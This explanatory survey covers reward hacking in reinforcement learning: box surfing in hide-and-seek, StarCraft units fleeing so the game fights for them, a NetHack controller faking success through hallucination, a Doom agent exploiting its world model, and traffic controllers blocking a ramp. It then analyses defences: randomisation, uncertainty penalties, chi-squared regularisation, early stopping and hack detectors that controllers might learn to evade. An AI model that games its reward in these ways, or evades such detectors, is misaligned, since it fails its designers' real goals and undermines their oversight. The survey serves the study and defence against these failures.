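A real person standing on a box cannot drag it across the floor by pulling on it. Every force the person puts on the box comes with an equal and opposite force on the person, so the pair stays where it is unless somebody pushes against the ground. In the simulator, the movement action applied a force directly to the player's body, whether or not the player was touching the ground, and nothing received an opposite push. The grab action tied the player to the box underneath. A force $F$ on the player therefore accelerated both of them,

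$$(m_{\text{player}} + m_{\text{box}})\,a = F - \text{friction},$$

as if someone outside the arena were pulling them along on a rope.

The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. Teams of one or two often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

Whether box surfing counts as a hack depends on the purpose of the game. It would have been useless to someone training a real robot to search a building. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers did not expect it. Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition produces new skills, so they left it in and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. In the same paper, they list it among the "small inaccuracies" that players exploited and call for ways to build environments without them.

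### Letting the game fight its own battles

The StarCraft units exploited the connection between two pieces of software. The benchmark replaces the game's built-in program for one army and leaves it in charge of the enemy. When the units ran out of their controlled area, the built-in program fought for them. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the reward was going up and the team thought the controllers were learning to fight, until they watched the battles. He calls the built-in program "pretty competent".

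Without shaping, the benchmark's reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so an untrained army that always loses averages −1. If two equal armies fight under the built-in program, each should win about half the time and average 0. Leaving the area takes one simple movement, whereas winning by skill requires several controllers to aim, retreat and coordinate. A more accurate measure of winning would not have helped, because the army did win.

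The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer step in. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) describe other measures that limit the game's help. An idle unit in StarCraft II automatically fights back when attacked, so they gave the learners copies of the units with this response switched off. They also allowed a unit to attack only enemies within a fixed range, partly because the game's attack command would otherwise walk it to a distant target.

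### Why patches come late

Each of these repairs worked against the exploit it was meant for, but was made only after a controller had found the exploit and somebody had noticed. An environment can also look sound because no controller has been good enough to reach the fault.

Dharna and colleagues give the example of a task in the dungeon game NetHack, where the controller must find a character called the Oracle somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods often failed. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained a controller with extra rewards from a model that had learned from a language model how to assess progress in the game. The controller succeeded 40 percent of the time, a rate no earlier method had reached.

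When Klissarov and colleagues looked at the controller's play, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. Hallucination gives every visible monster a new random appearance at each step, so eventually a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle. The program that tested for success checked only appearances, so it counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their controller found it because it explored better. If one learning method doesn't exploit an environment, that is therefore only weak evidence that another won't.

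Patching a benchmark after people have published scores also means new scores can't be compared with old ones. Samvelyan and colleagues ask users not to alter the game's mechanics or maps, so that results stay comparable.

### Randomising the simulator

Designers can make some faults harder to exploit, even before anyone has found them, by varying the simulator. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for quantities such as the robot's mass, ground friction and motor delay. Ha and colleagues say that this kind of noise can make walking controllers robust to many types of uncertainty. Designers usually vary the simulator to prepare a controller for a real robot that differs from the simulated one, but the variation can also spoil an exploit that depends on exact conditions.

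Suppose sliding along the floor earns 100 when the friction lies in a narrow band and 0 otherwise, while walking earns 60 at any friction. If the simulator's friction is fixed inside the band, the controller learns to slide. If the friction varies between episodes and falls inside the band in 10 percent of them, sliding averages 10 and the controller learns to walk. Sliding would have to work in more than 60 percent of episodes to average more than walking. But a controller that can sense the friction may slide when it is inside the band and walk otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64.

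Randomisation had mixed results in the hide-and-seek game. Baker and colleagues varied the number of players and boxes and the layout of the rooms. When they reduced this variation, fewer stages of strategy appeared, and the hiders sometimes learned to run away with boxes as moving shields. But box surfing appeared even in the fully randomised game, because every version of the arena let players push themselves along without touching the ground. To prevent surfing through randomisation, someone would have had to think of varying that rule, and they could then have simply fixed it instead.

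### Fireballs that never formed

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built one for a level of the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

For "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely in the game simulated by these predictions.

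In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, a trick that doesn't work in the real game. The predictor had seen only random play, so its predictions could be wrong when the controller moved in unusual ways. The controller also received the predictor's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

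Their defence was to make the predictions noisier. The predictor gives a probability for each kind of next frame, and the program draws a frame at random. A setting called the temperature (τ) controls the draw. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add to 1. If the predictor gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing, the chance stays at 10 percent with τ = 1, rises to 13 percent with τ = 1.15, and falls to about one in 3.5 billion with τ = 0.1.

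Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the controllers that had nearly perfect scores in the model. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the player did, so the controllers didn't need a trick to survive. At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. This unpredictability makes it harder to learn a trick that relies on the model's exact response, but dodging still works. At 1.30, the model was too difficult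 for the controller to learn as much.

Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a designer who had only the model would have chosen 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. Adding noise helped a great deal, but finding the right amount required testing in the real game.

### Penalising what the model doesn't know

Another defence lowers the reward wherever the learned model is likely to be wrong. If $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's uncertainty about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, the controller trains on

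$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

One way to estimate $u$ is to train several models on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. If a fireball vanishes in one model but flies on in the others, the disagreement lowers the reward for the trick. With a large weight $\lambda$, though, the controller stays close to what the recordings contain and has little room to improve.

Ha and Schmidhuber say that uncertainty estimates help to some extent but do not fully solve the problem. Models that learned from the same recordings can make the same errors, so they can agree and still be wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026), a system for robots, instead uses a separate network to estimate how far generated frames are hallucinated. A video model generates the next eight frames after each short series of actions, a reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the reward according to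 the network's estimate. That estimate is also learned, so a controller might learn to exploit its errors.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose alternating between the model and the real environment. The controller acts in the real environment for a while, the model learns from the new recordings, and training inside the model resumes. They also suggest rewarding the controller in the real environment for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. Although the controller should avoid uncertainty inside the model, seeking it in the real environment produces data that can correct the model's mistakes.

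### Robots trained in learned models

Several groups tried this kind of training on real robots in 2026, mostly starting from controllers that had learned by imitating demonstrations. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that practice inside a learned video model improved performance on a real robot. *WoVR+* (2026) used 100 demonstrations and 120 further attempts for each of six real-robot tasks, then ran 50 rounds of training inside the model with no new real data, and the improvements carried over to the robots. Its simulated episodes start from situations that the recordings support, which keeps the controller nearer to the data the model learned from.

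*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) compares seven learned models on two simulated tasks. Training controllers inside the models raised success rates in every configuration. With one type of reward, the best model for each task raised success from 44 to 75 percent on pressing a bell and from 55 to 71 percent on adjusting a bottle. Controllers trained in the original simulator still did better. On a real robot lifting a bottle, controllers trained in two of the models completed 25 and 30 percent of the task on average, compared with 10 percent for the starting controller.

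*WorldSample* (2026) warns that heavy reliance on imagined episodes can open a gap between the model and reality, because the models hallucinate and do not always follow the robot's actions. If a model shows a bottle rising after commands that would have missed it, training rewards those commands. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. It compares WorldSync, a model built to follow actions more faithfully, with an earlier model, Ctrl-World, using the same starting controllers and equal amounts of training. Final success rates on four real tasks were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the smallest difference amounts to three trials, but WorldSync did better on every task.

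These results show that learned models are now good enough to train useful robot controllers. They are weaker evidence about whether controllers exploit the models, because a controller can improve overall and still pick up habits that work only in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber published their Doom agent's scores in both the model and the actual game. Doing the same for robots would make such habits easier to spot.

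### Tests on the real system, and the circuit that became a radio

Testing on the real system exposes exploits that depend on a simulator's faults, because a real robot cannot, for example, surf on a box by pushing against nothing. Such tests are slow, however. *GroundedDream* (2026) compares three controllers on four tasks, with 50 trials per controller per task, and an operator had to reset the objects and arms before each of the 600 trials. Even with 50 trials, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and a failure that happens once in 200 attempts will usually not appear.

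Physical tests also have loopholes of their own. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but this one had to do without. An evolutionary program set the switches that connected ten transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output and gave each circuit the score

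$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\big(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\big).$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples. The constant $k$ converts frequency to voltage. The term after the plus sign counted only above 60 Hz, so circuits could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

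Of 20 runs, ten produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial.

The scoring left room for borrowed signals in two ways. First, it rewarded the strength of any signal, including noise, because evolution never got started in earlier trials without that reward. Second, it used 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so a borrowed signal had to look steady for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz wave.

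The designers had guarded against mains hum because they had thought of it, but they had not guarded against radio waves from the computers. A simulated circuit could have used these waves only if somebody had put them into the simulation. Bird and Layzell argue that in any simulation, the programmer decides beforehand what can influence what.

Some of the circuits that did oscillate stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground, and failed without it. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent.

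Measuring for longer or moving the board to another room would have revealed that the circuits were acting as radios. Bird and Layzell compare their circuits to organisms that become specialised to unchanging surroundings, whereas general solutions arise where conditions vary. The same reasoning supports varying the parts, the room and the equipment during a physical test. As with a simulator, this works only for the conditions someone thinks to vary, and in this case someone would have had to think of switching off the computers.

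## Traffic controllers that kept cars from merging, and limits on optimisation

Designers usually fix a reward or an environment only after someone has seen it exploited. Another group of defences keeps the flawed proxy but limits how strongly training optimises it. The idea is that a proxy can be a good guide to ordinary behaviour even if it is misleading at the extremes.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how reward hacking changes as controllers become more capable. Its best-known case is a simulated highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned controller sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars. Its inputs are the position and speed of each self-driving car and of the cars directly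 ahead of and behind it.

The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Controllers with small neural networks merged the self-driving cars into highway traffic, which slowed it slightly. Controllers with larger networks kept those cars stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp weren't moving.

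In an invented example, 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 25, and the average over all 21 cars is 23.8, so stopping scores higher on average speed. Over a kilometre of road, merging means each car takes 50 seconds, or 1,050 seconds in total. If the car on the ramp stops, the others take 40 seconds each, or 800 in total, so stopping is worse for total travel time once that car has waited more than 250 seconds. The stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its own speed can't fall below zero, but its commute time grows for as long as it waits.

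### Nine proxies and larger networks

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and setting the level of social distancing in an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas. For each proxy, they trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
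|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
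| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes, gradually |

The sudden falls, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, came with a change of strategy, such as from merging to blocking the ramp. Testing a series of small networks and extending the trend would have given little warning of them.

They also varied capability in three other ways. In the traffic task, they rounded the controller's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, they tested more of the population, which gave the controller better information. The proxy reward again hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm with the same kind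 of proxy.

Some of these failures are more convincing than others. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were in intensive care, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible illness might cause unrest, but some health officials would call it good policy.

In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true objective was to save the patient money, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The larger networks' treatment was more expensive overall, so they did worse on the true objective even though they protected the patient's health better.

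Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later trained new controllers on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. On the traffic task, the true reward, based on total commuting time, was −2,280 for a model of ordinary driving and −57,380 for a controller trained on average speed, about 25 times worse. Like the earlier controllers, it blocked the ramps. In the insulin task they swapped the roles, so that health was the true objective and the proxy put too much weight on saving insulin. Training on that proxy lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000.

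### Whether abler controllers hack more

Four of the nine proxies in Pan and colleagues' table did no harm at any network size. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than the one researchers often cite the paper for, that reward hacking gets worse as controllers become more capable. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks did better on the true objective. They steered more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some controllers, however, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so it survived without shooting.

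The NetHack controller that reached its goal by hallucinating also seems to support the claim, because earlier methods had missed the exploit. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) put its success rate at about 30 percent, while Dharna and colleagues report 40 percent. The controller received extra rewards based on which of two short game messages a language model, Llama 2, judged more promising. It received a further reward of 50 for finding the Oracle.

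The exploit took considerable skill. The controller had to survive thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould. After eating the mould, it had to stop attacking monsters so that one could stay close long enough to look like the Oracle. Controllers trained only on the reward of 50 never found the exploit, but they made no progress towards the real Oracle either. The comparison therefore can't show whether more capable controllers are more prone to cheating or just better at everything in the game.

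Other results in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the controller went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. When they stopped counting success during hallucinations, the original method still found the Oracle, though less often. Killing the pet that accompanies the player earns points, and a controller trained on the game score killed it 99.4 percent of the time. A controller trained only on the language model's judgements scored higher but killed its pet 33 percent of the time, with large differences between runs.

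Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from Minecraft. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and quickly closes the inventory, the item appears without having been made. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. A controller that had first learned from a broad collection of human play exploited this glitch and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another controller had learned only from the first minutes of people's games, when players make basic tools properly, and it did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. Its developers think this is because it was better at the basics, and real tools lead to larger rewards later.

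A more capable controller can therefore reach more exploits as well as the intended solution. Whether training settles on an exploit or the intended solution depends on which earns more proxy reward and which the controller finds first.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this fact. They start from a base policy, here called the trusted policy, such as the model of ordinary driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the trusted policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

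In ordinary traffic, high speeds and short commutes are correlated, so average speed is a proxy under this definition. Drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this hardly affects the correlation. The definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, which treats a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But the newer definition depends heavily on the choice of trusted policy. If that policy is very bad, a controller can neglect most of the task without its behaviour counting as reward hacking.

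The definition suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving away from the trusted policy, as a defence. Developers of language models already do this by comparing the two policies' actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that for controllers the comparison should cover the states that the policies visit, because small differences in action can add up. In the insulin task, a controller that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted policy's actions but drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

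Suppose a car can get permanently stuck. At each step, the trusted policy has a 0.01 percent chance of taking the action that causes this, and a new policy has a 1 percent chance. These probabilities differ by about one percentage point, but after 1,000 steps the trusted policy has about a 10 percent chance of being stuck, while the new one is almost certainly stuck.

### The chi-squared penalty

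Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Laidlaw and colleagues train the controller to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

The chi-squared term is zero if the two policies spend their time in the same way, and very large if the new policy often does something the trusted policy almost never does.

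The reason for this form becomes clear if one measures both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the trusted policy. If their correlation is $r$, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward, averages zero under the trusted policy and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A new policy can raise the proxy by moving to states where the remainder is large, which is what a hack does. But by a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can add at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the average. Any further gain must come from the true reward, so

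$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8, and the new policy spends half its time in situations that take up 1 percent of the trusted policy's time. If nothing else changes, $\chi^2$ is about 24, and the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward can account for a proxy gain of up to 2.95 standard deviations. Only a larger gain guarantees that the true reward has improved.

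The KL divergence, the usual penalty for language models, grows much more slowly than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the same example, the KL divergence is 1.6 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 4.9. If the trusted policy spent only 0.01 percent of its time in those situations, the KL divergence would rise to 3.9 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to 50. A large proxy reward from very unusual behaviour is therefore less likely to outweigh the chi-squared penalty.

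Nobody can add up visits to every state in a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between them. They tested the method on the three tasks from Pan and colleagues and on a small grid world, in which a robot should water tomatoes but also earns reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered. These are the true rewards, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

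| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst failures, but in the epidemic and insulin tasks only the penalty on visited states and actions improved on the trusted policy. It achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the epidemic task. In a fifth test, a language model trained on a flawed learned reward model did slightly better with the chi-squared penalty than with the usual one.

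The table shows the best penalty weight for each method, chosen using the true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward can't choose this way. The theory suggests a weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy, but using it requires an estimate of the correlation $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

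### When the good policy is far away

A penalty for distance from a trusted policy does not distinguish hacks from unfamiliar improvements. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the policy the designers want earns 20, and a hack earns 50. If the desired policy is at a distance of 4 from the trusted one, the penalty weight must be below 2.5, or the trusted policy will score higher. If the hack is at a distance of 20, any weight above 1.9 makes it score lower than the desired policy, so a weight of 2.2 works. If the hack is at a distance of only 5, the weight must be above 30 to do this, so no weight makes the desired policy score highest.

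Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable weight exists. In four grid worlds they compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and a policy trained on the true reward, with ten versions of each. With the chi-squared penalty and one way of adding randomness to the policies, a suitable weight existed in 60 percent of cases in one grid world, 40 and 30 percent in two others, and none in the fourth. With another kind of randomness, one existed in every case in one grid world and in none in the other three.

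They were promoting a rival method, and they only scored finished policies instead of training new ones with the penalty. A controller trained that way might have found a useful compromise between the safe policy and the best one. Still, their result shows a real limit of the method, which needs a trusted policy to start from and works best when that policy is already fairly good.

### Stopping early

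Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it before it does harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this would help. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength, and in 19.3 percent of the experiments the true reward peaked and then fell. The effect was weaker when the controllers gave little weight to future rewards.

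Their explanation uses the same picture as the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, in which each policy is a point in a solid region with flat faces and sharp corners, and each reward function is a direction. Optimisation first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the region, it can't go straight any further, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

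Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points north-east, 45 degrees away. Each unit of movement east raises the true reward by 0.71. The policy then reaches a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east. Each unit of movement along the wall raises the proxy by 0.5, so training continues in that direction. But that direction is 105 degrees from the true reward's, so each unit lowers the true reward by 0.26.

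A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction, its angle from the true reward's direction is at most θ + φ. While that sum is below 90 degrees, the true reward must be rising, so a safe rule is to stop training when the sum reaches 90 degrees. In the example, the sum is 45 + 60 = 105 degrees, so the rule stops training at the wall.

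The rule can also stop training when continuing would have raised the true reward. If the true reward had pointed south-east instead, each unit along the wall would have raised it by 0.97, but the rule would have stopped at the same place. Karwowski and colleagues report that early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward in their tests, but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average. The designer also has to supply the angle. The guarantee fails if the angle is too small, and training stops almost at once if it is too large.

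### Discounting uncertain rewards

Two methods from 2026 try to limit only the optimisation that looks suspicious. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of an action when estimates of it disagree. The controller picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average value estimated by five separate networks or tables, $\sigma_m$ is how much those estimates differ, and $\sigma_h$ is how much human judges differ about the reward. The experiments used $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. An action worth 12 with a disagreement of 1 from each source then scores 4, and an action worth 10 with a disagreement of 0.1 from each scores 8.3.

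Singha tested this in grid worlds with a goal worth 10 and "trap" squares that appeared to be worth 4 on every visit. On the smallest grid, an ordinary controller visited the trap about 16 times per episode, and the cautious one almost never did. A controller that measured the disagreement without acting on it still made 13.5 visits. Discounting by the networks' disagreement alone reduced the visits to 4, and by the judges' disagreement alone to 9.

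The judges were simulated, and Singha made one of them much less consistent on trap squares than elsewhere, which marked the traps as suspicious in advance. Real judges can agree on a wrong answer, as they did about the robot hand in front of the ball.

The cautious controller also appears to have failed at the task, mostly avoiding the traps without reaching the goal. On the largest grid, it averaged a reward of 1.23 and 2.7 trap visits per episode. An episode with that many visits that also reached the goal should have produced a reward of at least 13, even after the maximum step penalty of 8.

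Singha also tried the method on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated legged robots that can gain speed through joint vibration. A separate controller, trained with a penalty on joint acceleration, supplied reference returns of about 42 for Hopper and 110 for Walker2d. On Walker2d, ordinary controllers' returns rose to about 350, while the cautious controller's stayed near 110. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploits, but a robot that simply walked farther would also have earned more. Without a separate measure of the gait, the result shows that the method limits reward, but not whether it limits hacking. The method also required two to three times as much computation for training.

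### Checking an experience before learning from it

Modification-considering value learning, proposed by Opryshko and colleagues, filters the experiences a controller learns from. The training program first learns to predict rewards and returns from a set of experiences that contain no hacking. When a new experience's reward differs sharply from the prediction, the program trains two copies of the controller, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using its earlier predictions. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience and restarts the episode.

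In one test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, but it could also earn a bonus of 50 by holding still in a small region for 15 frames. The early data came from random movements, which almost never triggered the bonus, so the predictions gave the bonus no value. A copy trained on the bonus would spend its time in that region instead of reaching the target, so the old predictions would give the copy a low score and the program would reject the experience.

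If the predicted return is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the comparison guarantees that the program rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 3 points, for example, the program could still accept a hack that lowers the true return by 5 points.

On four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary training led to reward hacking. The two copies had to be trained for several steps, because after a single step their behaviour had hardly changed and there was nothing to compare. The checks made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

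Opryshko and colleagues planted the bonuses on the robots and chose conditions that random movement would rarely meet. A much simpler defence also did well in these tests. The researchers froze the reward predictions learned from the early data and trained controllers only on these predictions. The controllers matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but hacked the frozen predictions in one of the other two.

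The method offers no protection when the rewards in the early data already favour the wrong behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners. The predictions would assign high value to hitting targets from the start, so the program would not detect a problem with circling to hit more of them.

### Detecting a hack from outside

Pan and colleagues also proposed a test for detectors, called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must classify whether the unknown one is hacking. They collected 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks, leaving out ambiguous cases, and labelled 38 of them as problematic based on the true reward. Their detectors ran the unknown policy, compared its actions with those the trusted policy would have taken in the same situations, and classified it by either the average or the range of the differences over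 an episode.

The score below is the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Both columns use the Hellinger distance as the measure of difference.

| Fault in the proxy | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 57.1% |
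| Merge, speed instead of commuting time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector was reliable on every task, and a designer facing a new hack would not know which to use. The samples were also small. The first row has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0 percent means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly.

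In a larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 individual episodes that experts had labelled. The experts judged that 21.3 percent of the episodes contained hacking. The detectors caught 81.7 percent of these, and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct, which means roughly 375 hacks caught, 84 missed and 103 false alarms.

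These figures depend on how common hacking is. The detectors raised false alarms on about 6 percent of the clean episodes. If only one episode in a hundred contained hacking, they would raise about 600 false alarms in 10,000 episodes and catch 82 hacks, so only 12 percent of the alarms would be correct. Three of the study's 15 environments were designed to provoke hacking, so its hacking rate of 21.3 percent is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary projects.

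Two of the six detectors also need the true reward, because they look for a gap between it and the proxy. Removing either one reduced overall accuracy more than removing any of the other four. These two can help only if someone can measure the true reward at least occasionally.

Shihab and colleagues report that their countermeasures, which included changing the reward and restricting behaviour, reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent and lowered performance by 9.1 percent. They expect worse results in real use, partly because controllers may learn to evade the detectors. Pan and colleagues suggest building a detector into the training objective to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the controller would then be optimising against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to this.
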